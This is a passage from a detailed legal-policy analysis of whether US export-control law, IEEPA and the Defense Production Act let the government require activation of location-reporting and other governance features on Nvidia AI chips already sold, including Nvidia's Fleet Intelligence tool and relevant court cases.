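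BIS could get around this by issuing licences that require the buyer to activate a named governance feature within, say, 60 days of a notice from BIS. The feature could stay dormant for years, and the eventual notice would trigger a duty the buyer had already accepted rather than impose a new one. For future sales, this would achieve most of what an activation order does. It would not cover chips exported without such a clause, including the many that could go to Malaysia without any licence before November 19, 2026. The duty would also lapse if BIS stopped requiring a licence for that model, as it might when the model ages.

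BIS has more leverage if the applicant obtained the licence with a false statement. Such a licence is void from the day BIS issued it, so the shipment was unlicensed. Under General Prohibition Ten, an owner who learned of this would need BIS's permission to keep running the chip. In return, BIS could ask the owner to activate a reporting feature, or even one that restricts the chip, and the owner would find it hard to refuse.

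### Letters and settlements

BIS can also require a licence by writing to a single company, as it did with Nvidia in August 2022. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the existing rules. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to about $5.5 billion. Letters of this kind don't mention activation, but once a company needs a licence to sell to a market, BIS can make a governance feature a condition of granting it.

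A company that relies on a licence exception, which is a standing permission to export without applying, is not much safer than one that holds a licence. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke exceptions too, according to *§ 764.6 Protective administrative measures* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

Settlements can go further than licences because the company is bargaining over a punishment. In 2018 the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, which BIS had cut off from American parts, agreed to pay $1 billion, replace its board and, for ten years, accept compliance coordinators chosen by BIS. No export rule gives BIS a general power to replace a foreign company's directors, but ZTE agreed because it would probably have gone out of business otherwise.

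The threat behind such a deal is a denial order, which bars a company from trading in items under US jurisdiction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revisions to Export Enforcement Provisions* (2020) extended the standard order to transfers within a foreign country, so a company under such an order can't get around it by buying used chips from another company in the same country. A cloud company facing a denial order might well agree to switch on reporting in all its chips, regardless of when it bought them, and its consent would remove most of the doubt about older chips. But the settlement would bind only that company, and BIS would first need a violation that it had a fair chance of proving.

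### Updates that need permission

Sending driver software abroad is an export, but most exports don't need a licence. The regulations don't cover software that a company has published for anyone to download and pass on freely, apart from some encryption software. Nvidia posts many drivers on its website, so it and BIS could disagree about whether this exclusion applies to them. The chip controls also cover software for developing or producing advanced chips more clearly than software for running them. Nvidia may therefore be able to send an ordinary driver to Malaysia without a licence under today's rules.

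Even if a driver does need a licence, an exception called TSU lets companies send existing customers updates without one, as long as the updates only correct errors and don't add capabilities. Adding a governance feature, such as a location check, to a bug fix might therefore mean the update needs a licence.

BIS could write a rule, or send Nvidia a letter, requiring a licence for drivers that run advanced chips in certain countries, and then license only the versions that include the reporting feature. This is among BIS's better legal options for chips already sold, because it regulates a new export of software rather than the past export of hardware. It also applies when the chips' owner has no plans to buy anything more. If Nvidia declined to write the feature, its customers in those countries would get no new drivers and would soon complain to Nvidia.

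Withholding new drivers would put little pressure on some owners, because their old drivers would keep working. A laboratory training new models will want the latest software within months, but a hospital group running the same image-recognition system may be content with its old driver for years. BIS would also be withholding security fixes from lawful owners until they complied, which seems at odds with its role as a security agency. It could allow urgent fixes, but each one would give owners less reason to install the version with the feature.

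### The terms BIS has actually set

In October 2023, when BIS tightened its chip rules, it asked the public for technical ways to keep buyers from combining large numbers of advanced chips to train powerful AI models. It raised the possibility of exempting chips with such limits built in from some controls. The exemption would have given companies a reason to add limits to new chips, but it would not have required owners of existing chips to do anything.

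A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) offered a different trade to data centres abroad. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let a data centre apply for approved status, subject to a review against "detailed and verifiable criteria". Suppliers could then ship to an approved data centre without a separate licence each time. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that applicants might have to give details of their customers and security measures, and that the host government would have to assure the US government that the technology would be safe. *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024), an alert from the American law firm Nixon Peabody, notes that the authorization covered controlled software as well as hardware, provided that each shipment matched the items and address in the data centre's entry.

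Approved status of this kind gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) more continuing influence than a single licence, because the data centre wants to keep the status and BIS can revoke it. *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List*, a BIS rule from December 2024, removed three companies from the wider validated end-user programme. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a vendor's summary, reports that the Korean memory makers Samsung and SK hynix now hold annual licences in place of their expired status. When a company must reapply every year, BIS can ask for something new each time.

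In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reports that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and that BIS was still "engaging" with them about what these involved. Such requirements could include a governance feature, but the department did not say in its statement that they did.

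The most detailed public terms are those for selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse these sales and began to judge them case by case. To qualify, an exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

- sales to China and Macau will stay at or below 50 per cent of the computing power of the same product sold for use in the United States;
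- the exports won't delay American customers' orders;
- the buyer screens its customers and has described its physical security;
- BIS has a list of intended remote users from China, Russia and six other countries;
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample of every shipment in the United States before export.

None of the listed terms requires a governance feature, even though the destination is the one that worries the US government most. But the terms would make adding one fairly easy. Only exports from the United States qualify, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States, where somebody could install a feature and check it before delivery. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the laboratory test as one of "performance and security", but the rule's criteria for it concern performance, such as memory bandwidth. Under the rule, BIS will also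 check exporters' certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", which could include a location report.

The H200 terms also show that BIS's threat to refuse a licence is less useful when both sides know that the government would like to grant it. Tahir (2026), in *NVIDIA (NVDA) Must Comply with Strict U.S. Licensing Terms*, relays a Reuters report that Nvidia resisted the customer-screening terms and that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, insisted on them. Lutnick was in an awkward position because the administration had only just decided that it wanted these sales to happen. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described the January 2026 policies as sending "mixed signals" about how far Washington would go to control chips after shipment.

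### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced a requirement of its own that is close to a licence condition. The Fleet Intelligence requirement covers "non-US Neocloud providers", foreign companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nvidia described Fleet Intelligence as a secure tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits". It said that it had introduced the tool in 2025 and that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites after shipment and backed legislation to give BIS's new remote access rule explicit congressional authority.

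Nvidia's technical description from May 2026 presents Fleet Intelligence mainly as a maintenance service. The customer installs a small program, or agent, on each server. The agent sends data on power, temperature, use, memory errors, network links, and driver and firmware versions to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it collects. The agent is read-only, so it can't change the server's settings. It is therefore a reporting feature, but it collects far more than a location check needs.

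The service can also verify a chip cryptographically. The GPU measures its own firmware and signs the result with a key on the device, and an Nvidia server compares it with the expected values, daily or on demand. This check works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The agent runs on the older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, but the service can't verify them cryptographically. For those chips, BIS would rely more heavily on software that the customer controls.

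Nvidia's May description explains that customers can view their chips by "compute zones", such as groups of machines enrolled at the same site, but not how the service establishes location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service combines the agent's readings with communication delays to estimate where the equipment is. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives an accuracy of about 20 miles at best. That number comes third-hand from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, and describes delay-based checks in general, not a test of Fleet Intelligence.

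Locating a chip to within 20 miles (32 kilometres) requires a server very close to it, because that distance corresponds to a round trip of about a third of a millisecond in optical fibre. An error of that size would still be too large to tell neighbouring data centres apart, or to separate Johor Bahru in Malaysia from much of Singapore. But even an error ten times larger would be small enough to show that a chip had gone from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, more than 2,000 kilometres away. The more serious problem, which Voltgrid News also reports, is that a well-resourced adversary might make a chip appear to be somewhere it isn't.

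#### What Nvidia can enforce

Nvidia's announcement included no start date, list of chip models or penalty for refusing. Nvidia also didn't say whether the requirement covers chips that customers already own, which is the most important question for activation. The figure of 100,000 GPUs is hard to interpret because Nvidia didn't say how many chips the requirement would eventually cover.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, published on November 6, relays Bloomberg's account that computing providers in the region must register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, and that those who refuse lose partner status. Voltgrid News calls the tool a condition of buying, which may be right, but Nvidia did not say so in its announcement. Either way, unless the original sales contract let Nvidia add the requirement later, its leverage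 over chips it has already sold would come mostly from the customer's wish for more chips or partner status.

That may be enough for many customers. On November 26 CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* (2026) relayed a report that Nvidia had stopped shipping chips to the region as the United States tightened its controls. A few days later Martin asked Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the American server company International Computer Concepts, about Fleet Intelligence. Although BIS had not yet asked for activation, Rudometkin said that his company, which has a hub in Malaysia, would adopt the tool if promising to do so helped customers get approved.

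BIS could issue licences that require the buyer to keep Fleet Intelligence running and to share the results. Switching it off would then violate federal export rules as well as Nvidia's terms. BIS would not have to design anything or compel Nvidia to write code. However, BIS would be relying on the tool to check on customers whose business Nvidia wants, and Nvidia controls the tool and could change it.

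### Owners who need nothing more

All of these methods depend on the owner wanting something. The owner of the Virginia chip needs no export licence to run it or to buy more for use at home, and Nvidia's new requirement doesn't apply to American cloud companies. BIS might have leverage over the owner if the owner also had data centres abroad, but many American owners don't.

The owner of the Malaysia chip is much easier to influence while it is growing. It probably wants newer chips, current drivers and partner status, and it could lose all three by refusing. It becomes harder to influence if it decides it has enough computing power or starts buying chips from a Chinese supplier. A Malaysian bank or university that runs chips for its own use isn't a neocloud, so Nvidia's requirement doesn't cover it. If such an owner keeps its chips where they are and stays on an old driver, BIS has nothing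 to withhold and again has to argue that ECRA lets it order activation.

This leverage is weakest over diverted chips. Their holders already can't lawfully get supplies or support without BIS's permission, so threatening to cut off either changes little, and a smuggler has no reason to install an agent that reports to Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* noted at the tool's launch that Nvidia could not use it to switch off chips it found in China. The tool might still help if the first buyer had enrolled a chip before it was smuggled. The chip would then stop appearing in the buyer's records, and BIS could ask the buyer where it went.

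## Emergency economic powers

An owner who wants nothing from BIS can ignore its conditions, but the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) doesn't depend on anyone applying for permission. Congress passed it in 1977, and presidents use it mostly for sanctions, such as freezing a hostile government's bank accounts. Unlike ECRA, it gives the President an express power to "direct and compel". The President can use that power only during a declared emergency, and only over property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

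### The declared emergency

The President must first identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to American national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, and declare a national emergency over it. The statute, as published by the Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC), requires a new declaration for any new threat. A president could not, for example, base an activation order on an old emergency over Iran.

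In practice, this requirement is easy to meet. When companies challenged President Donald Trump's emergency tariffs, the government argued that courts could not review an emergency declaration. Chief Justice John Roberts noted in that case that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, the oldest from 1979, and that Congress needs a veto-proof majority to end one against the President's wishes. The U.S. Code requires the President to consult Congress where possible and report to it every six months, but not to get its approval.

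The smuggling of AI chips to China would plausibly qualify as a threat from abroad. The requirement that the threat come from abroad would matter more if officials were worried about an American laboratory training a dangerous model in the United States, because that threat is domestic. Foreign spies who might steal the model would be a foreign threat, but an order based on that threat would have to address the theft rather than the training.

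### Compelling or preventing use

The central provision, section 1702(a)(1)(B), lets the President regulate, "direct and compel", prevent or prohibit, among other things, the holding, use, transfer or export of "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". Either the person or the property must be subject to American jurisdiction.

The power to compel "use", read literally, would let the President order someone to run a chip with its reporting feature on. However, the chip's user is its owner, and an owner such as a Malaysian company in Malaysia is not normally subject to American jurisdiction. The government would have to argue that the chip itself is subject to that jurisdiction, wherever it is. Treasury's sanctions rules generally treat property that way only if it is in the United States or an American holds it, so the government would do better to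 cite export control law, which takes a wider approach.

To activate a feature that restricts a chip, the government could rely on IEEPA's power to "prevent" use. Such an order would fit the statute's usual purpose. In the tariff case, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson quoted a 1977 Senate report that described the power as one to "control or freeze property transactions where a foreign interest is involved", and a chip that stops working without a new certificate resembles a frozen bank account. IEEPA also requires no violation, so it is a better basis than ECRA for restricting a chip in lawful use.

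Freezing property is different from taking it. According to notes in the U.S. Code, a 1941 amendment to IEEPA's predecessor, the Trading with the Enemy Act, greatly broadened the President's powers to take and liquidate foreign-owned property. Congress left the power to take ownership out of IEEPA. In 2001 it added a power to confiscate, but only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has suffered an attack. An order that permanently disabled a lawfully bought chip would leave the owner with title to a useless object, which a court might treat as confiscation. An order that slowed the chip reversibly would be legally safer.

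A company that refuses a valid order faces a civil penalty of up to the greater of $250,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. Wilful violations are crimes. IEEPA also protects a company that obeys, because nobody is liable "in any court" for what they do in good faith under such an order. If a Malaysian customer sued Nvidia in California for tampering with its chips, Nvidia could use this defence, which it would not have if it had activated the feature voluntarily, but a court in Kuala Lumpur would not have to accept it.

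### The Iranian assets case

The best authority for the power to compel is *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the deal that freed the American hostages in Iran. President Jimmy Carter had frozen Iranian government property in November 1979, ten days after the seizure of the U.S. embassy in Tehran. Dames & Moore, an American engineering company, said Iran's atomic energy agency owed it about $3.4 million for studying sites for a nuclear power plant. It sued and obtained attachments, court orders that hold a defendant's property to cover a possible judgment. Under the hostage agreement, the United States had to cancel such attachments, move the frozen assets out of American banks and send the companies' claims to an international tribunal.

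The Court held that IEEPA let the President cancel the attachments and order the banks to transfer the assets to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It rejected Dames & Moore's argument that the President could only continue a freeze or lift it, because that reading would have made the words "transfer," "compel" and "nullify" meaningless. Under IEEPA, the President can therefore compel a private American company to take an affirmative step with foreign property it holds.

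The Court held that IEEPA did not authorize the President to suspend the claims themselves, because a lawsuit to establish a debt "does not focus on any particular property within the jurisdiction". It upheld the suspension anyway, mainly because Congress had long accepted presidents' settling claims against foreign governments. Presidents have no similar tradition of ordering firmware changes, so an activation order would have to fit within IEEPA's text.

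Dames & Moore also had a weaker interest in the property than a chip owner would. It obtained its attachments under a Treasury licence that it knew the government could revoke at any time, whereas someone who bought a chip outright had no such warning.

### Whether signing firmware is a dealing in the chip

The banks in *Dames & Moore* held the Iranian assets, and moving those assets was clearly a "transfer". Nvidia, an American company, doesn't hold the chip in Malaysia, but it employs the engineers and owns the code and the signing key.

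The government's best answer relies on another part of the same provision, which covers "exercising any right, power, or privilege with respect to" foreign property. Only Nvidia can decide what firmware the chip will accept, and that is a power over the chip in the everyday sense of the word. The order would also list particular chips, unlike the lawsuits in *Dames & Moore*, which concerned no particular property. The Court there quoted an appeals court that called IEEPA's language "sweeping and unqualified".

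Nvidia would reply that "power", listed between "right" and "privilege", means a legal power, such as the power to sell something. A locksmith who knows how to open a customer's safe has no legal power over it. Nvidia could add that it owns new firmware until delivery, so an order to write the code would concern property in which no foreigner has an interest.

Whether emergency powers cover an activation order may depend on how much work the feature still needs. If the reporting feature is finished and needs only a signed message to unlock it, an order to sign that message for 3,000 listed chips in Malaysia would concern foreign property fairly directly, and a court could reasonably uphold it. If Nvidia first needed a year to develop the feature, the order would mostly concern Nvidia's own staff and code, and upholding it would require a much broader reading of the word "use" than *Dames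 & Moore* did.

The President could avoid this argument by banning supply instead of compelling activation. An order could ban Nvidia from supplying any drivers or support for foreign-owned chips in certain countries, with a licence for drivers that include the reporting feature. IEEPA sanctions normally combine bans with licensed exceptions. Owners could still keep their old drivers, as they could if BIS required licences for new ones.

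For a reporting feature, the government could also use IEEPA's separate power to require records and information. The President may require "any person" to keep a full record of a covered transaction and to provide "complete information" about property in which a foreigner "has or has had any interest". This power explicitly covers information from before, during or after a transaction, whereas ECRA refers only to information in general. An order could require Nvidia to report the location of every chip it sold to a foreign buyer, and Nvidia might be able to comply only by switching on the location check. But Nvidia could object, as it could under ECRA, that a duty to report information doesn't include a duty to build the tool that collects it. IEEPA's provision on producing documents covers those in a person's "custody or control", which favours Nvidia's reading.

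### Foreign technology already installed

IEEPA also supports rules on foreign technology inside the United States. In Executive Order 13873, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain*, Trump (2019) found that foreign adversaries were increasingly creating and exploiting weaknesses in such technology. The U.S. Department of Commerce finalized the rules that carry out the order in *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2024). The rules cover products from companies under a foreign adversary's ownership, control, jurisdiction or direction. The adversaries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the law firm Sidley's *U.S. Commerce Department Issues First-of-Its-Kind Determination Banning Certain Software Products and Services*.

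Nvidia is an American company that has most of its chips made in Taiwan, so these rules don't ordinarily cover its chips. The rules could cover a Chinese company's chips in an American data centre. The Commerce Secretary can ban a transaction or impose "mitigation measures" on it, according to the law firm Lewis Brisbois' *BIS Issues First Ever Final Determination Against U.S. Company*. Requiring a Chinese chip to run only with a monitoring function switched on might well count as such a measure.

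Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, was the first company that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) banned under the rules. The *Final Determination* (BIS, 2024) reasoned that antivirus software runs at the core of the operating system, with access to everything on the machine, and that Russian law obliges Kaspersky to help the security services. Russia could therefore use an update to install malicious code, or withhold updates and leave American customers exposed. BIS barred Kaspersky from new agreements with Americans from July 20, 2024. From September 29, it also barred Kaspersky from sending updates to existing customers and from running its cloud-based threat network on their machines.

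The ban affected software that people had already bought and installed because it stopped Kaspersky from updating it. BIS did not require anyone to remove the software or stop using it, according to Fenwick's *BIS Prohibits Transactions With Kaspersky Lab in Its First Final ICTS Determination*. BIS might have been able to go further, since Executive Order 13873 covers the "use" of foreign technology as well as transactions in it, according to *Executive Order 13873 on Securing the ICT and Services Supply Chain*, a summary by the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. BIS also didn't order Kaspersky to send a final update that disabled the software, which would have been much closer to an activation order. The case is therefore good evidence that the government can cut off updates after a sale, but weak evidence that it can require a supplier to send one.

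The Kaspersky process took nearly three years. The Justice Department referred the company to Commerce in August 2021, and Commerce signed the final decision in June 2024, after a subpoena, an initial decision and written responses from the company. A president who used IEEPA directly could act much faster.

Foreign customers could use BIS's reasons against American chip designers. A Malaysian official could similarly describe such a designer as a company that has privileged code on local machines and whose government can order it to use that access.

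### Foreign interests in the three test chips

The Malaysia chip easily meets the requirement of a foreign interest, because a foreign company owns it outright. The holder of the diverted chip may not have good title to it, because it was smuggled, but IEEPA requires only "any interest", and the Malaysian company that first bought the chip may still have a claim to it. The foreign threat is clearest for the diverted chip. For both chips, it remains uncertain whether an order to Nvidia counts as an order about the chip.

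The Virginia chip is the hardest to reach because an American company owns it and runs it in the United States. The government would have to find some smaller foreign interest, and the Kaspersky decision shows that BIS will look widely for one. In that decision, BIS relied on a Russian company's rights in the software, the foreign ownership of Kaspersky's American subsidiary, sales by a Swiss affiliate, and the storage of American users' data on Swiss servers. For the Virginia chip, BIS might point to a foreign bank that made a loan secured by the server, a foreign company whose patented technology is in the chip, or a foreign customer who rents it.

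The renting customer's interest is the most convincing of these. In January 2021, President Trump relied on IEEPA in Executive Order 13984 to direct the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. However, a renter's interest lasts only as long as the rental. It might justify a reporting feature that runs during foreign rentals, but it gives the government little basis for controlling the chip after an American customer takes over.

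The patent argument would cover far too much, because almost every computer in the United States contains some foreign technology and the requirement of a foreign interest would therefore exclude almost nothing. In the Kaspersky case, the Russian company's control over the software was also the source of the danger. By contrast, a Dutch bank's claim on a server in Virginia would be unrelated to the threat the President had declared.

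The records power is slightly more promising, because it extends to property in which a foreigner "has had" an interest. The Taiwanese manufacturer may have owned the Virginia chip before Nvidia did, which could support a demand for records about the chip. But the President may use the records power only when exercising IEEPA's main powers, which require a current foreign interest in the property.

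### The tariff ruling

On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. He then relied on IEEPA's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property to impose duties, including a duty of at least 10 per cent on imports from all trading partners.

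Chief Justice Roberts wrote the majority's textual analysis, which Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Elena Kagan, Neil Gorsuch, Amy Coney Barrett and Jackson joined. IEEPA doesn't mention tariffs or duties, although Congress uses such words whenever it gives the President tariff powers. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax. IEEPA also lets the President regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the government's reading would have made the statute partly unconstitutional.

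Justice Kagan made the point with arithmetic. The provision has nine verbs and eleven kinds of dealing in foreign property, so it authorizes

$$9 \times 11 = 99$$

different actions. None of the other 98 raises revenue. Each imposes a penalty, restriction or control on foreign commerce.

An activation order fits this test better than tariffs do. The statute lists both "direct and compel" and "use", and ordering a location check raises no revenue. The government had argued that tariffs lie between compelling and prohibiting, but the Court answered that taxes are different in kind. That objection doesn't apply to an activation order, which is a form of compulsion. The Court also declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports.

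Other parts of the majority's reasoning would help Nvidia. No earlier president had found a tariff power in IEEPA, which the Court treated as "strong evidence that it does not exist". Presidents have used IEEPA to make banks move money, but in no well-known case has one used it to make a manufacturer reprogram goods it has already sold. The majority also contrasted IEEPA with a trade law that lets the President take whatever action he "deems necessary" to adjust imports. IEEPA has no such clause, so the government couldn't use a general power like the one in ECRA to cover what IEEPA's text leaves out. The majority also called *Dames & Moore* "exceedingly narrow".

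#### The major questions doctrine

Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to read highly consequential powers into ambiguous statutes without clear authorization from Congress. The Court had used it in 2023 to reject the cancellation of $430 billion in student loans, and had earlier rejected a vaccine mandate covering 84 million Americans on similar grounds. Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined this part of his opinion. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough to decide the case. Justices Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented and argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs statutes.

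The three justices who used the major questions doctrine don't fully agree about it. Gorsuch requires Congress to speak clearly when it gives away a major power. Barrett regards the doctrine as a way of reading words in context and would accept less obvious clues that Congress granted the power. The law firm Venable (2026) lists this disagreement as an open question, along with what counts as "vast economic and political significance".

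An order to activate location checks in foreign-owned chips would probably not be significant enough to trigger the major questions doctrine, because the firmware would cost little. A power to shut down AI data centres around the world would be much more likely to trigger it. Even then, Nvidia could not rely on the doctrine alone, because six of the nine justices did not apply it to IEEPA in the tariff case. It would need to win on the ordinary meaning of the statute's text, as the companies in that case did.

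The justices could divide differently over the chip in Virginia. Kavanaugh's exception to the major questions doctrine is for foreign affairs, and he, Thomas and Alito have supported the doctrine in domestic cases. Six justices might therefore require clear authorization from Congress if a president relied on a minor foreign interest to take control of computers across American data centres.

### Whether ECRA leaves IEEPA less room

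The Export Administration Act of 1979 expired in August 2001, and President George W. Bush declared an emergency in Executive Order 13222 to keep the export regulations in force. Presidents renewed that emergency every year. For 17 years, until Congress passed ECRA in August 2018, American export controls rested mainly on IEEPA, including BIS's power to require a licence for a chip.

This history supports the government on jurisdiction. During those years BIS applied its rules to American goods that foreigners moved from one foreign country to another, so the government has long treated IEEPA as reaching goods in foreign hands. But the rules mostly restricted movements and dealings, much as ECRA does now, so they are not a precedent for ordering a designer to change a chip that stays where it is installed.

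Nvidia could argue that ECRA has since narrowed the President's options. Kagan reasoned that an unlimited tariff power in IEEPA would have made Congress's limited tariff laws pointless, since a president could avoid them by declaring an emergency. Nvidia could say that a president likewise shouldn't be able to declare an emergency to avoid Congress's definitions of the events that export law controls. If a court agreed, the order would fall into Justice Robert Jackson's *Youngstown* category for presidential actions that go against Congress's implied will.

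The government has a good reply. ECRA expressly preserves other laws that authorize export controls, and presidents kept renewing the 2001 emergency after ECRA passed. ECRA also gives the President broad powers with few of the caps and time limits that Congress puts on tariffs, so an IEEPA order would bypass fewer limits here than it would for tariffs. ECRA probably doesn't displace IEEPA, but it gives a court a reason to read IEEPA's vaguer words narrowly. That risk is smaller for "direct and compel" than for "regulate".

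The national emergency that President Bush declared in 2001 would be a weak basis for an activation order. His order cited foreigners' unrestricted access to American technology, but it tied the threat to the expiry of an export law that Congress has since replaced. A president could easily declare a new emergency over chip smuggling, which would be harder to challenge.

### Firmware as information

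IEEPA does not let the President "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" the import or export of information or informational materials. Congress added this exemption in 1988 for publications, films and similar works. In 1994 it widened the exemption to any information, "regardless of format or medium of transmission", and added CD-ROMs to the examples. The exemption matters for activation orders because they rely on sending code abroad.

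The statute's examples of information are mostly things that people read, watch or listen to, such as photographs, artworks and news feeds. Firmware is also data, and Nvidia could send it on a CD-ROM, but it makes a machine work and hardly anyone reads it. BIS made a similar distinction in the Kaspersky decision, which exempted training, advice and threat reports that were "purely informational or educational" but banned software updates. The ban included updates to the lists of virus signatures, which are closer to information than firmware is.

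In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on the exemption to block parts of President Trump's first attempt to ban the video app TikTok under IEEPA, because the ban would have indirectly restricted the videos that users shared. Those rulings give Nvidia only limited help, since a location check, unlike TikTok, carries no one's expression.

The exemption also does not protect information whose export the government controls under two sections of the Export Administration Act, but Congress repealed both sections in 2018. The government would argue that ECRA's controls have taken their place, and Nvidia would argue that the exclusion no longer applies. The dispute may not matter much for an ordinary software driver, which the old sections might not have covered.

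The exemption limits the powers to "regulate or prohibit" but does not mention the power to "direct and compel". Read literally, it would restrict a ban on sending drivers to Malaysia more than an activation order that required a company to send one. A court might reject that distinction, since forcing a company to change what it exports also regulates the export. The government's safer argument is that firmware isn't informational material.

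## The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the President direct private companies to serve the national defence, mostly by making them put the government's orders first. It does not require a foreign connection, whereas export control law depends on a chip's movement or use abroad, and IEEPA depends on a foreign interest in it. Those two laws therefore give the government little power over a chip that an American company owns and runs in Virginia. The DPA's main powers are temporary, and as of December 5, 2026, they were due to expire in six days.

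### Whether the Act is in force

Most of the Act expires on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. Congress missed the 2025 deadline, and the main powers lapsed on September 30. A spending law revived them in November and extended them to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In December 2025 the annual defence authorization act moved the date to September 30, 2026, according to the report's 2026 update.

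Congress then passed another short extension, a clause in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) that moved the expiration date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The clause became law on September 2 as part of a stopgap spending act. The act passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The main powers are therefore in force, after a gap of about six weeks in the autumn of 2025.

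Congress looks likely to extend the DPA again. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that senators expect another stopgap spending bill, lasting until February or March. On December 3 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards combining a stopgap with the defence authorization bill, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). Congress used spending laws to extend the DPA in November 2025 and September 2026, so it would be surprising if the next stopgap left it out.

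Congress may also narrow the Act. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41–0 for H.R. 7688, which would extend the main powers to September 2031. The bill would let the President use the priority power only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A president could meet that condition fairly easily by declaring an emergency over chip smuggling or a dangerous AI model. Palmer's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), offered in the House in June, would instead extend the existing powers to 2031 unchanged.

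After the 2025 lapse, the law firm Haynes Boone concluded that agencies could not place new priority contracts, but could arguably still place priority orders under framework contracts that already had that status. If the authority lapsed again at the end of December, a president who had given Nvidia a valid order on December 10 could probably still enforce it in January, but might have no power to issue a new one.

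### How a priority order works

Section 4511 of title 50 of the U.S. Code gives the President two powers, to set priorities among contracts and to allocate resources. BIS administers both for most industrial goods, under rules called the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. A priority order works as follows:

1. A senior official finds that a programme is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Under Executive Order 13603, the Secretaries of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security make this finding for programmes in their own fields, so BIS can't make it alone.
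2. An agency or its contractor places an order with a priority rating and a delivery date. A DO rating puts the order ahead of ordinary business, and a DX rating puts it ahead of DO orders too.
3. The company must accept the order if it is capable of filling it, unless one of a few exceptions applies. It may not charge more, or set worse terms, than it does for comparable customers.
4. The company fills the rated order before others and passes the rating on to its suppliers.

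A company that wilfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, which is negligible for Nvidia, but its executives could face up to a year in prison. The government can also ask a court to enforce the order.

The finding about national defence is the easiest part of invoking the Act. Levin (2025), testifying to the House for the Congressional Research Service, said Congress had broadened the Act's definition of national defence. It now includes protecting critical infrastructure, both physical systems and computer systems. In October 2026 the government announced up to $150 million for oil refineries under the Act's funding powers (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, criticizes presidents of both parties for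 stretching the definition. An administration that can treat petroleum storage as national defence should have little trouble doing the same for AI chips.

Section 4511 requires two more findings only when the government controls the "general distribution" of a material in the civilian market: that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market. A single order to Nvidia for one service probably wouldn't need these findings, though the Congressional Research Service describes them as conditions on the priority power generally.

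### Whether the government can order activation as a service

Writing and signing firmware for an AI chip fits fairly easily within the Act's definition of either services or materials. A service includes any effort needed for the use of an industrial resource or a critical technology item, and materials include technical information and services that support a product's use.

The customer is harder to identify. A rated order is a purchase, so someone has to pay and the company has to deliver something. The Defense Department could buy a signed update and a monthly report on the chips' locations. But the machines belong to someone else, and the department's order would give Nvidia no right to alter them. The government would have to send the owner a separate order to install the update, and cloud companies don't normally sell the government monitoring of their own servers.

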